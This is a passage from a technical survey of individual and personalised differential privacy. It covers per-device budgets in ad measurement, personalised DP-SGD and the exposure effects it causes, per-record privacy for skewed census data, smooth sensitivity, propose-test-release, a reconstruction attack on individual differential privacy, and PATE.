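Her device also keeps the privacy budget. Tholoniat and colleagues observed that ordinary differential privacy, which has one budget for the whole population, cannot describe this arrangement, so they analysed it with individual losses. Cookie Monster divides time into periods such as weeks and gives each device a separate filter for every advertiser and every period. When the shoe company asks for a report covering the past four weeks, the device checks all four filters. If Ann saw a relevant advertisement in only one of those weeks, only that week's filter records a loss. A device with no relevant data records no loss.

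Google's system already gave devices this discount without a proof that it was sound, and Tholoniat and colleagues supplied one. On test data, Cookie Monster's answers were 1.16 to 2.88 times as accurate as those from a version of Google's system with a comparable privacy guarantee. The single central budget in a design by Meta and Mozilla ran out very early. Mozilla adopted the prototype in its draft for a web standard.

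With this saving, a device's remaining budget depends on which advertisements its owner saw, so that budget must stay hidden from the advertiser. A device that has run out of budget must therefore still send a report, leaving out the affected weeks, and the advertiser cannot tell it from a report by somebody who saw no advertisements. As a result, the totals are too low by an unknown amount, and the paper discusses ways to reduce this bias. The guarantee also covers each advertiser separately, so Ann's total loss grows with the number of advertisers who request reports.

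Big Bird, a 2025 successor to Cookie Monster by several of the same researchers, addresses that last problem. It adds a limit across all advertisers to the separate limits, with rules that keep one advertiser from using up everyone's share. The researchers built it into Firefox. In October 2025, Google announced that it would retire its own measurement system, on which Cookie Monster's prototype ran, while work on a common standard continued at the World Wide Web Consortium.

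### Do models forget the records that run out?

In model training, the records with the largest gradients use up their privacy budgets first. These are usually the records that the model handles worst, such as unusual cases or members of a small group that differs from the rest. After that, training continues only on the remaining records, so the model can lose what it had learned about the ones that dropped out.

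The running example shows an extreme case if everyone has a budget of 4, enough for one release in the worst case. All three people take part in the first noisy maximum. The person with 90 doesn't have enough budget left for a second, so releases two to six report a maximum of 40, plus noise. Then the person with 40 runs out too, and releases seven to a hundred report a maximum of 10. Each release is private and correct for the records it used, but the series as a whole is completely misleading about the data.

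The MNIST experiment has a milder version of the same effect. In the tuned runs, Feldman and Zrnic found that hard-to-classify images tended to exhaust their budgets. At an epsilon of 1, the number of images that dropped out right after the planned steps was about the same as the number the model still misclassified, which suggests that few of the hard images had budget left. They ran no extra steps in that case, and they warn that too many extra steps can leave few records remaining, with a lot of noise on their gradients.

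Their main safeguard is to set the budget to cover the planned steps at the full clipping threshold. No record can then use up its budget before those steps end, so the model gets everything that ordinary private training would have given it. Only the extra steps use a reduced set of records, and the analyst can skip them. The number of active records is a simple sum, so the analyst can publish it with noise and stop when it falls too low, or monitor training accuracy in the same way. Average accuracy could still hide a decline for a small group, and their experiment did not report accuracy for separate groups.

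Peinemann and colleagues use the filter to guard against forgetting when a trained model has to learn from new data drawn from a different part of the population. Under ordinary accounting, the old records have already used up their privacy budget, and training on the new ones alone could make the model forget what it learned from the old. With individual accounts, old records that haven't used their full budget can be used in training alongside the new ones without weakening the privacy guarantee. On such a stream, this did significantly better than extra rounds on the new data alone. Old records that have used their full budget still can't be included, and these are typically the unusual ones with few others like them.

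## Privacy budgets assigned in advance to each person or record

A budget is a limit on privacy loss that the data holder accepts beforehand and must respect whatever the data are, whereas an individual loss is calculated from a person's data. A privacy filter can enforce budgets while the analysis runs. The methods below instead set the noise and each record's influence at the start, so everyone's limit holds for the whole analysis.

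Suppose one of the three people in the running example asks for a loss of at most 1 at order 2, while the other two accept 4. The data holder agrees before learning anyone's value. Any of the three might have had 100, so noise with a standard deviation of 50 guarantees only that the loss is at most 4. To keep the promise through noise alone, the data holder must double the standard deviation to 100. This makes the result less accurate, even though two of the three didn't ask for more protection. Personal budgets are therefore useful only if the data holder can meet them with a smaller loss of accuracy.

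### A separate epsilon for each person

Jorgensen, Yu and Cormode (2015), in *Conservative or liberal?*, argued that a single epsilon protects some people too little and others more than they want. In their *personalised differential privacy*, each person u has a budget Φ(u). An algorithm A meets these budgets if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ only by the record of some person u, and for every set S of outputs,

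Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^Φ(u) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

This is the ordinary definition with a different level for each person, and like Ghosh and Roth's definition, it covers every value the person might have. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* notes that the algorithm also satisfies ordinary differential privacy at the largest budget. *Heterogeneous Differential Privacy*, by Alaggan and colleagues, also lets budgets differ between pieces of information about the same person.

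Jorgensen and colleagues' sampling mechanism turns any ordinary private algorithm into a personalised one. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, and the data holder wants to estimate the share of "yes" in the wider population. Fifty cautious people have a budget of 0.1, and fifty relaxed people have a budget of 1. The data holder picks a threshold t, here 1, and keeps everyone whose budget is at least t. Anyone with a smaller budget ε stays in with probability

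(e^ε − 1) / (e^t − 1)

A cautious person's record is sampled with probability 0.105/1.718, or about 6 per cent. On average, three of the fifty cautious people remain, along with all the relaxed ones. The data holder then runs an ordinary differentially private algorithm with an epsilon of t on these 53 or so records, and keeps the list of sampled people secret.

The relaxed people have a loss of at most 1 because the last step is 1-private. The algorithm has a 94 per cent chance of never using a cautious person's record, in which case the output has the same distribution as if they had stayed away. In the other 6 per cent of cases, their record can make an outcome at most e, or about 2.72, times as likely. On average, the factor is at most 0.939 + 0.061 × 2.72, which is about 1.105, or e^0.1, matching their budget of 0.1.

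The threshold strongly affects the error. With t = 0.1 the data holder keeps everyone's answers but must add ten times as much Laplace noise as with t = 1. If the population is evenly split, the standard error of the estimate is about 15 percentage points with t = 0.1 and about 7.4 with t = 1, even though the data holder discards almost half the answers with t = 1. *Personalized DP-SGD using Sampling Mechanisms* (2023) describes an alternative that splits the data into parts and adds different noise to each part's result.

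### What personal budgets gain over a simple cut-off

Giving all 100 people the strictest budget is an easy baseline to beat. The data holder could instead drop the fifty cautious people and publish an ordinary 1-private average of the rest, which has a standard error of 7.6 points, almost as low as with the sampling mechanism.

*Limits of Personalizing Differential Privacy Budgets* (Cyffers and Ziani, 2026) works out how much this cut-off loses in general. It considers estimating the mean of numbers from a range of length 1, where neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. Its threshold estimator picks one epsilon, discards the data of everyone with a stricter budget, and gives everyone else that epsilon.

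The best known alternative is a weighted average with a single draw of Laplace noise. If person i has weight w_i and the noise has scale η, replacing their record moves the average by at most w_i, so their loss is at most w_i/η. The data holder can therefore make each weight proportional to the person's budget, up to a cap, and meet every limit with the same noise. In the example, each relaxed person gets ten times the weight of a cautious one, and the standard error falls from 7.6 to 7.0 points.

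Cyffers and Ziani compare the mean squared errors of the two estimators:

- If some records are private and the rest are public, the threshold estimator's error is at most 2 times that of the weighted one.
- With two finite budget levels, it is at most 4 times as large.
- With m levels among n people, it is at most m² times as large, and never more than (1 + log₂ n)² times.

The factor of 2 arises because two independent unbiased estimates with squared errors a and b combine into one with error ab/(a + b), which is never less than half the smaller of the two. The threshold estimator does at least as well as the better single source, so its error is at most twice the combined error. The ratio comes close to 2 only when both sources are about equally good. For instance, it is 1.95 with 10,000 private records at an epsilon of 0.001 and 12 public records. It quickly falls to 1 as the proportions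 move away from such values. With two finite levels, the ratio can exceed 2. For two people with budgets of 1/2 and 1, it is about 2.07. Four times as much data would give a factor of 4.

The gap can grow when there are many budget levels. Take one person with a budget of 1, two with 1/2, four with 1/4, and so on for ten levels, or 1,023 people. Whatever threshold the data holder chooses, the number of people left times their epsilon stays below 2, so the noise scale is always above 1/2. The weighted average can use the sum of all the budgets, 10, so it needs a scale of only 1/10. Its squared error is about 20 times smaller.

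Cyffers and Ziani conclude that the gains are modest in most practical settings, and that a single threshold is easier to audit and explain. A single threshold also gives participants who would accept weaker privacy more than they require. Their proofs cover only means, Laplace noise and pure differential privacy. The weighted average is known to be the best estimator for two privacy levels, but nobody knows whether a better one exists for more levels.

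Other problems lack such a theory, so the evidence comes from experiments. *Personalized Differential Privacy for Ridge Regression* (2024) reports lower test error than a non-personalised baseline on synthetic data and medical costs, with budgets of 0.01, 0.2 and 1.0. Such a gain depends heavily on the baseline, since any method will look good against one that gives everybody an epsilon of 0.01.

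Dong and Ge (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Gaussian Mean Estimation under Personalized Differential Privacy*, studied data from a bell curve, where a single value can be arbitrarily far from the mean. Sort the n budgets from strictest to most relaxed, and let σ be the standard deviation of the data. They prove that any estimator meeting the budgets must, with probability at least 1/4, have an error of at least a constant times

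max over k of σ / (ε₁ + … + ε_k + √(n − k))

Their own estimator matches this up to logarithmic factors when n is large enough. In the denominator, the k strictest people count only through the sum of their budgets, while the others count as ordinary data. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 people have a budget of 0.001 and the other 100 have a budget of 1. The maximum is at k = 9,900, where the denominator is 9.9 + 10, so the 9,900 strict people contribute about as much as the 100 relaxed ones. The error is then of the order of σ/20. Without privacy it would be σ/100, and with only the 100 relaxed people it would be of the order of σ/10.

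The list of budgets can itself be sensitive. If an algorithm must hide whether someone took part, publishing the budgets of everyone in the data would reveal this. For this case, Dong and Ge use a private procedure to group the budgets into coarse bands, then work with the bands. They reach the same error rate but need a larger dataset.

### When the budget depends on the data

The budget a person asks for can also reveal what is in their record, as the bids in Ghosh and Roth's auction could.

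Protecting each person's budget as part of their record removes nearly all the benefit of assigning different budgets. Under this definition, a neighbouring dataset can change a person's value and budget together, and the stricter of the two budgets limits the privacy loss. Cyffers and Ziani prove that any algorithm satisfying this definition must also satisfy ordinary differential privacy at 2ε* for everyone, where ε* is the strictest budget a record can have. They credit this well-known but previously unpublished result to Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao.

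Changing one record of any dataset to a record with budget ε* changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^(ε*). Changing that record again, to any other record, changes the probability by at most the same factor. Together the two changes can turn any record into any other, so the probability of an outcome differs between neighbouring datasets by a factor of at most e^(2ε*), however large the budgets are. Most researchers therefore fix the list of budgets separately from the data and assume that the two are unrelated. Cyffers and Ziani credit Chaudhuri and Courtade (2025) with the first real progress in over a decade on relaxing that assumption.

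Economic statistics instead need a privacy loss that openly depends on the data. The United States Census Bureau publishes employment by county, and in a rural county one hospital or retailer may provide most of the jobs. Enough noise to hide that employer would ruin the statistic, and capping its contribution would make the total far too low. Seeman, Sexton and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Answering Queries on Skewed Data via Per Record Differential Privacy*, therefore let the privacy loss grow with the size of the record.

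In *per-record differential privacy*, the data holder publishes a policy function P that assigns a loss to every possible record. For every α above 1 and any two datasets that differ by a record r, the Rényi divergence of order α between the output distributions must be at most α·P(r). The value of P for an actual record stays confidential because it would reveal the record's size, but a firm that knows its own size can look up its loss.

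The noisy maximum in the running example satisfies this definition, with P(v) = v²/5,000 for a person with value v. The data holder could have published this function before collecting any data. If a person's value is v, their privacy loss at order 2 is at most v²/2,500.

Unlike Ebadi and colleagues' function E, a policy function can grow without limit, so there may be no bound that holds for everyone. A policy function also gives the weakest protection where a large firm is likely to need it. For example, everybody may know that a county's only hospital is in the data, while its payroll is secret. Under Seeman and colleagues' rule for groups of records, replacing a record r by r′ can produce a divergence of up to 2α(P(r) + P(r′)). If the hospital has a large P, an observer may be able to tell its true payroll from a very different one.

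Seeman and colleagues meet the definition by *unit splitting*. The data holder cuts each large record into smaller ones, then adds ordinary Gaussian noise scaled to the size of the pieces. A record cut into k pieces has k² times the privacy loss of a single piece, so the loss becomes very large for very large firms. *Slowly Scaling Per-Record Differential Privacy* (Finley, Caruso and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) illustrates the problem with six firms that have 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 10,000 employees. With pieces of at most ten employees and a noise variance of 50, the largest firm's loss is a million times that of the smallest.

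Their remedy is to apply a slowly growing function f to the total, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and then undo the function. A firm with s employees can move the transformed total by at most f(s + a) − f(a), where a is a small constant that keeps the function well defined. Its loss is

P = (f(s + a) − f(a))² / (2σ²)

With σ = 2, the fourth root and the logarithm give these losses:

| Employees | Unit splitting | Fourth root | Logarithm |
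|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.5 | 10.6 |
| Standard deviation of the published total | 7 | 8,800 | 74,000 |

The errors in the last row follow from Finley and colleagues' variance formulas. The true total is 10,070, so the errors in the right-hand columns make those results close to useless, although the privacy losses are low. Reducing σ to 0.2 would cut the fourth-root error to about 800 but multiply every loss in that column by 100. The example shows how slowly the losses can grow with size, but it doesn't compare the methods' accuracy at the same level of privacy. Finley and colleagues reported useful accuracy in tests on two real datasets.

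They also propose noise that doesn't depend on the total but has thicker tails than Gaussian noise. When a large firm leaves, the output distribution shifts by the firm's size. The thicker tails make the original and shifted distributions overlap more, so they are harder to tell apart, and the privacy loss can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the firm's size. They argue that a weaker guarantee may be acceptable for large firms, since these often have to publish similar figures anyway.

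The size of a group can also set the loss. Pujol and Desfontaines asked whether members of larger groups could get stronger protection if the published count may have a larger error. Fitzsimons (*Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups*, 2026) answered this for separate groups whose counts may be off by a fixed proportion on average. Adding Gaussian noise to the logarithm of a count makes the loss fall as 1/n² for a group of n people, and he proved that no method can make it fall faster. With an allowed error of 10 per cent, the simplest version of his method gives a P of about 61 for someone counted alone, 1.2 in a group of ten and 0.013 in a group of 100. The formula is public in advance, but a person's loss depends on how many others are in the group.

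### Individual sampling rates and clipping thresholds

Most work on personal budgets in machine learning builds on DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. It trains on noisy sums of clipped gradients, as in the earlier gradient example, but each step uses only a random batch of records. If each record enters a batch with probability q, the clipping threshold is C and the noise has standard deviation σ, the Rényi loss of order α after T steps is roughly

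2Tα · q²C² / σ²

Boenisch and colleagues (2023) gave each person a different loss by changing either the sampling rate q or the clipping threshold C. *INO-SGD* describes both versions. In the sampling version, records with stricter budgets enter batches less often, and all records have the same clipping threshold. The clipping version samples all records at the same rate but gives those with stricter budgets lower thresholds, so they have less influence on each update. Since both q and C are squared in the formula, a person with a quarter of the Rényi budget needs half the sampling rate or half the threshold. The noise is the same for everyone because each step publishes only one noisy sum.

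The sampling version has generally produced more accurate models. *Personalized Privacy Amplification via Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that unequal sampling rates would save little under ordinary differential privacy, because the single guarantee has to cover the record with the highest rate. With personal budgets, each record can have the guarantee that its own rate provides.

Both versions make the model learn less from cautious people. This does little harm if their data resemble everyone else's, but a group may be cautious because its data are unusual. If patients with a stigmatised disease ask for strict budgets, a diagnostic model could become worst at recognising that disease, which would harm later patients who have it.

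*INO-SGD* shows how this happens even when the groups are the same size. Suppose a relaxed group and a strict group have gradients that point in partly opposite directions. The relaxed group's total gradient is larger because its records enter more often or have higher thresholds. If it is large enough, each update improves the model for the relaxed group and makes it worse for the strict one. In ordinary training this phase eventually ends, because the relaxed group's gradients shrink as the model fits its data. Private training allows only a limited number of steps, and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the budgets ran out before the phase ended.

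The INO-SGD method reduces the weight of records that the model already handles well, because giving the strict group's gradients more weight would break that group's budget. It lowers the weights gradually, so that adding a record changes the weighted sum by no more than that record's own threshold. Keeping only the hardest examples would also break the budgets, because one new record could push others out of the selection. In tests on images, accuracy for the strict groups rose by about 10 per cent, and overall accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. The relaxed groups did moderately worse in some of the tests. In most of these tests, each data owner had entirely different classes of image, which should make the imbalance most severe.

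### Exposure that depends on other people's budgets

The sampling version also makes people's choices affect one another. Boenisch and colleagues fix the average batch size to keep training stable, so if some records enter a batch less often, others must enter more often.

Suppose the planned average sampling rate is 1 per cent, and relaxed people have four times the Rényi budget of strict ones, so they need twice the sampling rate. If half the people are strict, the relaxed ones are sampled at 1.33 per cent. If 90 per cent are strict, that rate rises to 1.82 per cent. The noise rises in the same proportion, so the approximate formula gives the relaxed people the same loss as before. But they now enter more batches, with more noise in each, so the algorithm is different and has a different set of (ε, δ) guarantees.

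Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026) showed in *Your Privacy Depends on Others* that this can change how exposed a person is. The data holder calibrates the training so that each person's guarantee holds at one chosen pair of ε and δ, such as an ε of 8 with a tiny δ. Two algorithms can give the same guarantee at that pair and different guarantees at every other, and an attacker's success depends on the whole curve of pairs.

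They first calculated the effect for a typical small training run, with 50,000 records, batches of 128 and five passes through the data. One group kept an ε of 8 and a δ of 10⁻¹², while the size and budget of the other group varied. The attacker's *advantage* is the share of members that the best attack identifies minus the share of non-members that it mistakes for members. For the group with an ε of 8, the advantage ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending only on the other group's size and budget. It was highest when many of the other records had much stricter budgets.

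None of this violates the formal guarantee, because an ε of 8 allows an advantage of up to 0.9993, well above even 0.4. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that a person's exposure stays the same whoever else takes part, although someone who chose 8 would reasonably expect it to.

Kaiser and colleagues then tested whether the effect appears in real models. They randomly gave each record one of two budgets, varied the proportions and trained 512 *shadow models*, copies trained on different halves of the data. For each record, they compared the outputs of models trained with it and without it. A larger gap between these outputs makes it easier to tell whether the record was in the training data. In nine of ten settings, covering financial records, speech data and images, the gap grew significantly for both groups as the share of records with the stricter budget rose. The exception was the full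 MNIST dataset of handwritten digits.

They repeated the test with the clipping version, where the theory predicts no such dependence because a person's guarantee depends on the ratio of the noise to their own threshold. They still measured a trend, but it was about ten times smaller, so the sampling rates probably cause most of the effect. They attribute the smaller trend to the way different thresholds change what the model learns. The effect may be weaker in ordinary use, because they chose a very small δ to make it easier to measure.

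A data holder could also cause the effect deliberately by setting budgets below the limits people have agreed to, and groups of participants could do so by coordinating their choices. In a separate test on credit-card data, Kaiser and colleagues gave 1,000 randomly chosen target records an ε of 32 and lowered everyone else's from 32 to 4. Exposure rose for 62 per cent of the targets and did not change for the others. The test used 64 models for each target and setting, 256,000 in all. Kaiser and colleagues tested only the case where one party controls all the other budgets, and they expect a coalition's effect to grow with its share of the data.

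To fix this, Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to the promise, alongside ε and δ. It limits how far the person's whole curve of possible attacker error rates can be from the curve for ordinary training, where everyone has that person's budget. A data holder who can't meet this limit with individual sampling rates can switch to individual clipping thresholds, or add public data to control the mix of budgets. Promising the entire curve would be more precise, but Kaiser and colleagues think participants would find it even harder to understand than ε. They leave a complete practical defence as an open problem.

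## Losses for one fixed dataset

The *dataset-specific loss* fixes the real dataset but still takes the worst case over the record that changes, so it covers people with unusual records as well as typical ones. Most of the sources define neighbours by replacing a record, so this section does the same unless otherwise stated.

*Generalized PTR* (Redberg, Zhu and Wang, 2023) defines the loss as a function ε(X) of the dataset X. An algorithm A has this loss if the usual (ε, δ) inequality holds with ε = ε(X), in both directions, between X and every neighbour X′. If A adds Laplace noise of scale b to a function f, the log ratio of its output densities on X and X′ is at most |f(X) − f(X′)|/b, so ε(X) is the local sensitivity of f at X divided by b. The largest ε(X) over all datasets is the ordinary epsilon.

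In the running example, Laplace noise of scale 100 on the maximum gives a worst-case epsilon of 1. The local sensitivity at the dataset {10, 40, 90} is 50, so the loss for this dataset is 0.5. This measurement is sound because the data holder chose the noise without looking at the data. Halving the noise in response would bring the loss on this dataset back up to 1, but the noise scale would then depend on the data.

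### Why noise cannot follow the local sensitivity

Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith (2007), in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, used the median to show why scaling noise to the local sensitivity fails. If five people have the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, the median is 0 and stays 0 whichever record is replaced. The local sensitivity is therefore 0, so the method adds no noise and publishes exactly 0.

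If one record changes so that the data are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, the median is still 0, but replacing one more 0 with 100 would move it to 100. The local sensitivity is therefore 100, and the rule adds a lot of noise. If the noise is continuous, the probability of publishing exactly 0 is zero.

Both datasets have the same median, but only the second gets noise, so an observer who sees an exact 0 can rule out the second dataset. If they know the other four values, they also know that the fifth person has 0 and not 100. A smaller epsilon doesn't help, because it only widens the second dataset's noise. Delta doesn't help either, since it would have to be 1 to cover the difference.

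### Smooth sensitivity

Nissim and colleagues repaired the rule by scaling the noise to a quantity that changes only slowly from one dataset to the next. The *smooth sensitivity* of f at a dataset x is

S(x) = max over all datasets y of LS(y) · e^(−β·d(x, y))

where LS(y) is the local sensitivity at y, d(x, y) is the number of records in which x and y differ, and β sets how quickly distant datasets stop mattering. S is never below the local sensitivity, and it changes by a factor of at most e^β between neighbours. It is also the smallest function with both properties.

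For the data 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, the local sensitivity is 0, but a neighbouring dataset has a local sensitivity of 100. The smooth sensitivity S is therefore 100·e^(−β) for the original data and 100 for the neighbour. With β = 1/6, these are about 85 and 100, so the two noise levels are now hard to tell apart.

The output distributions for two neighbouring datasets then differ in their centre and, slightly, in their width. Half of epsilon covers the difference in centre and half covers the difference in width. The difference in width restricts the choice of noise, because if two Laplace curves differ in width by even 1 per cent, the ratio of their heights grows without limit far from the centre. Pure differential privacy therefore needs noise with much heavier tails, such as noise with density proportional to 1/(1 + |z|^γ) for some γ above 1. Laplace noise works if the data holder accepts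 a small δ and uses a smaller β.

The method helps most with large, well-spread data. For 10,001 people with values spaced evenly from 0 to 100, an epsilon of 1 and γ = 2, the smooth sensitivity of the median is about 0.026 and the noise has a scale of about 0.16, whereas noise based on the global sensitivity would have a scale of 100. For the five people above, the smooth sensitivity noise would have a scale of about 500, making the answer useless.

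Smooth sensitivity is harder to compute for other functions, and for some it is NP-hard. To get around this, Nissim and colleagues proposed *sample and aggregate*, which computes the function on many small random samples and publishes a noisy combination of the results. Later work has looked for better noise distributions. In 2025, Hladík and Tětek introduced PolyPlace, a distribution that approaches Laplace noise as the smoothness parameter goes to zero.

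### Propose-test-release

Smooth sensitivity can be large even when no single record matters. Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, point out that one extremely distant value can inflate the noise on a median whose local sensitivity is 0. Their own method, *propose-test-release*, avoids this by sometimes refusing to answer. In its simplest form it has three steps:

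1. The data holder proposes a bound b on the local sensitivity without looking at the data.
2. The algorithm finds how many records would have to change before the local sensitivity exceeded b, and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to that number.
3. If the noisy number is at most log(1/δ)/ε, the algorithm publishes only a symbol meaning "no answer". Otherwise it publishes the result with Laplace noise of scale b/ε.

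Changing one record changes the true number in step 2 by at most 1, so the test is ε-differentially private. If the local sensitivity is above b, the true number is 0, and the data pass only if the noise exceeds log(1/δ)/ε, which happens with probability δ/2. If the local sensitivity is at most b, the noise in step 3 is large enough to limit that step's privacy loss to ε. The whole procedure satisfies (2ε, δ)-differential privacy for every dataset.

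With an epsilon of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the noisy number must exceed 13.8. Suppose the data holder proposes b = 0 for the median. The five-person dataset is one change away from a positive local sensitivity, so the algorithm almost always refuses, as it does on the neighbouring dataset. In a dataset of 99 people, 90 with the value 100 and nine with 0, forty records would have to change before any single record could move the median. This dataset almost always passes, and the algorithm then publishes the exact median, 100, without noise. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (2014) gives a formal proof that this noise-free version is private.

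Dwork and Lei argue that a refusal is often no great loss, because a statistic that one record can change a lot may carry little information about the data. To estimate the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the data, their algorithm divides the possible answers into bins on a logarithmic scale and computes how many records would have to change to move the answer out of its bin. To keep refusals rare, it tries again with the bins shifted by half their width in case the answer lies close to the edge of its bin. When the data come from a reasonably smooth distribution, the chance of a refusal shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

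*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) describes two practical weaknesses of propose-test-release. Someone must guess a good bound, and the distance in step 2 is often infeasible to compute. For statistical estimation, the computing time often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Differentially Private and Scalable Estimation of the Network Principal Component* (2025) also identifies computing the distance as the main difficulty, but uses the method because smooth sensitivity did not really improve on global sensitivity in its problem. A variant in *Renyi Differential Privacy of Propose-Test-Release* (2022) still publishes an answer with Gaussian noise when the test fails.

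### A definition that protects only the real dataset

Soria-Comas and colleagues changed the definition of differential privacy instead of the algorithm. Their "individual differential privacy" requires the dataset-specific loss to be at most epsilon only for the real dataset D, so it doesn't constrain pairs of datasets that don't include D.

Soria-Comas and colleagues argue that individual differential privacy gives a person all the protection they need. Someone deciding whether to contribute wants to know that the answers would be almost the same without them, and the data holder knows the real dataset by the time it answers. In the 99-person example, no individual can affect the median, so publishing it exactly seems to reveal nothing about anyone. Ordinary differential privacy also limits what people can learn about groups. Soria-Comas and colleagues regard this as a by-product that reduces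 accuracy, since the purpose of statistics is to learn about groups.

Under their definition, Laplace noise scaled to the local sensitivity is enough. They compared the ranges that contain the noise 95 per cent of the time for a median, with epsilon, local sensitivity and smooth sensitivity all equal to 1. The range was ±3 under their definition, and ±34 or ±102 for smooth sensitivity with two kinds of heavy-tailed noise. The constants in the 2011 full version of Nissim and colleagues' paper reduce the last two to about ±23 and ±76. For counts, their definition doesn't reduce the noise, because every dataset has the same local sensitivity.

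The proof that local noise satisfies the definition uses a noise scale computed from D for both D and the neighbour D′. With the data 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, that scale is zero, so the proof compares the exact medians of D and D′. Both are 0, which gives a loss of zero. But a data holder who really had D′ would have computed a local sensitivity of 100 and added noise. An observer doesn't know which dataset is real, so the loss that matters to them is that of the whole rule, including its choice of noise, and between these two datasets it is infinite.

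The definition therefore covers the algorithm that the data holder chooses, but not how the data influenced that choice. In an extreme case, the data holder could choose an algorithm that ignores its input and always prints "0, 0, 0, 0, 100". Its output is the same on D and on every neighbour, so its loss under the definition is zero, although it publishes everybody's value.

### Rebuilding a dataset at almost no recorded loss

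Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, turned this gap into a practical attack that uses the mechanism Soria-Comas and colleagues recommend. The attacker asks whether more than b people have some property, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One record can change this answer only if the number of such people is exactly b or b + 1. In every other case the local sensitivity is 0, so the mechanism returns the exact answer.

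The attacker gives each question a tiny epsilon of 10⁻¹⁰, so any noise is enormous and easy to spot. Suppose six people have incomes of 5, 8, 15, 16, 17 and 18, and the attacker wants to know how many earn less than 10. They first ask whether more than three do. The reply is exactly 0, so the number is at most two. They then ask whether more than two do, and receive something like 9,450,462,193. This reply is noisy, so the number is two or three, and the first reply rules out three. The attacker can then split the range into smaller pieces until they know every income.

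On a bank's records of 45,211 people with 17 attributes each, the attack recovered the full dataset with about 5.4 million questions. It would have needed 5.2 million without any protection. The total recorded loss was about 0.0005, and the attacker could have made it as small as they liked by asking each question with a smaller epsilon. Two questions were enough to find out whether a person with a unique combination of known attributes was in the data.

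The recorded total is correct under the definition. Losses add up over repeated releases, as they do in ordinary differential privacy, and post-processing doesn't increase them. The definition also meets the *axiom of choice*, which requires that picking at random between two private algorithms be private. None of these properties stops the attack, because the total doesn't account for the choice of noise at each step.

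Ordinary differential privacy prevents this attack through its guarantee for groups. If changing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, then changing a thousand records changes it by a factor of at most e^(1000ε). With the bank's total ε of 0.00054, this factor is about 1.7, so the results could not determine any thousand records. Soria-Comas and colleagues acknowledge that this record-by-record argument fails under their definition, because each step uses an algorithm adjusted to a different dataset. They offer a version that also covers groups up to a chosen size k, but Protivash and colleagues' attack works on it whenever the dataset has at least 2k records.

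Adding some noise to every answer is not enough either. If the data holder adds 1 to every local sensitivity, the noise in the attack has one of two scales, one twice the other. The attacker can split the epsilon over many repetitions of the same question and look at the spread of the replies. With 1,000 repetitions, this identified the right scale in all two million simulations. It works at any epsilon because the ratio between the scales stays the same.

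Protivash and colleagues also proved, more generally, that any definition of this type lets the data holder reveal, at any epsilon, whatever information guided the choice of algorithm. If the choice must not depend on the data, the algorithm has to protect every possible dataset and its neighbours, which is ordinary differential privacy.

According to Protivash and colleagues, a group of economists and statisticians who wanted the Census Bureau to stop using differential privacy had mentioned mechanisms of this kind as a possibly sensible alternative. In 2023, Soria-Comas and co-authors still described the protection for individuals as the same as that of ordinary differential privacy. *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases via Individual Differential Privacy* applies individual differential privacy to publishing whole datasets. It sorts each attribute, groups similar values into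 clusters, replaces each value with its cluster's average and adds noise scaled to the local sensitivity of that average. A one-off release doesn't let an attacker choose millions of questions, so this attack doesn't apply directly. But the noise scale still depends on the real data, so the epsilon doesn't account for what that scale reveals. The paper also argues that people are at least as well protected as they would be by the clustering alone, which is a separate and more modest claim.

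### Agreement among models as a source of privacy

A dataset-specific loss is more useful when the data holder fixes the algorithm before measuring the loss. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known example in machine learning, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE).

PATE splits the sensitive data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples. PATE adds Laplace noise to the vote counts and reveals only the winning label. A "student" model learns from these labels, and the data holder publishes only the student. Each person's record affects only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote per example.

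With noise of scale 20, as in their experiments, each label has a worst-case epsilon of 0.1. Suppose the teachers are choosing between ten labels and the winner leads every rival by 200 votes. The noise then changes the result with probability at most about 0.1 per cent, whether or not one teacher votes differently. The winning label is nearly certain in both cases, so its privacy loss is below 0.0002. The other labels can still have a loss of up to 0.1, but the vote almost never produces them. If the vote is close, the winning label's loss is not reduced in this way.

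Papernot and colleagues used a version of this argument to bound the total loss over all the labels the student requested. The table shows the effect on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Labels requested | Epsilon from the simple analysis | Epsilon using the actual votes | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (δ = 10⁻⁵) | 100 | 5.80 | 2.04 | 98.00% |
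| SVHN (δ = 10⁻⁶) | 1,000 | 26 | 8.19 | 90.66% |

These were strong results for their time, when private gradient descent reached 97 per cent accuracy on MNIST at an epsilon of 8. In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) switched to Gaussian noise and used a private test of agreement to avoid answering when the teachers disagreed. Answering in those cases would lose more privacy, and the label would probably be wrong. Their version cut the epsilon to a quarter or less of the earlier one on a character-recognition task, and reached values below 1.

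The smaller epsilons in the table are computed from the teachers' actual votes, so they depend on the sensitive data. Papernot, Song and colleagues therefore compute the smooth sensitivity of the loss bound and publish the bound with noise scaled to that sensitivity. This added less than 50 per cent to the raw figure. A later section covers the general problem of disclosing such numbers.

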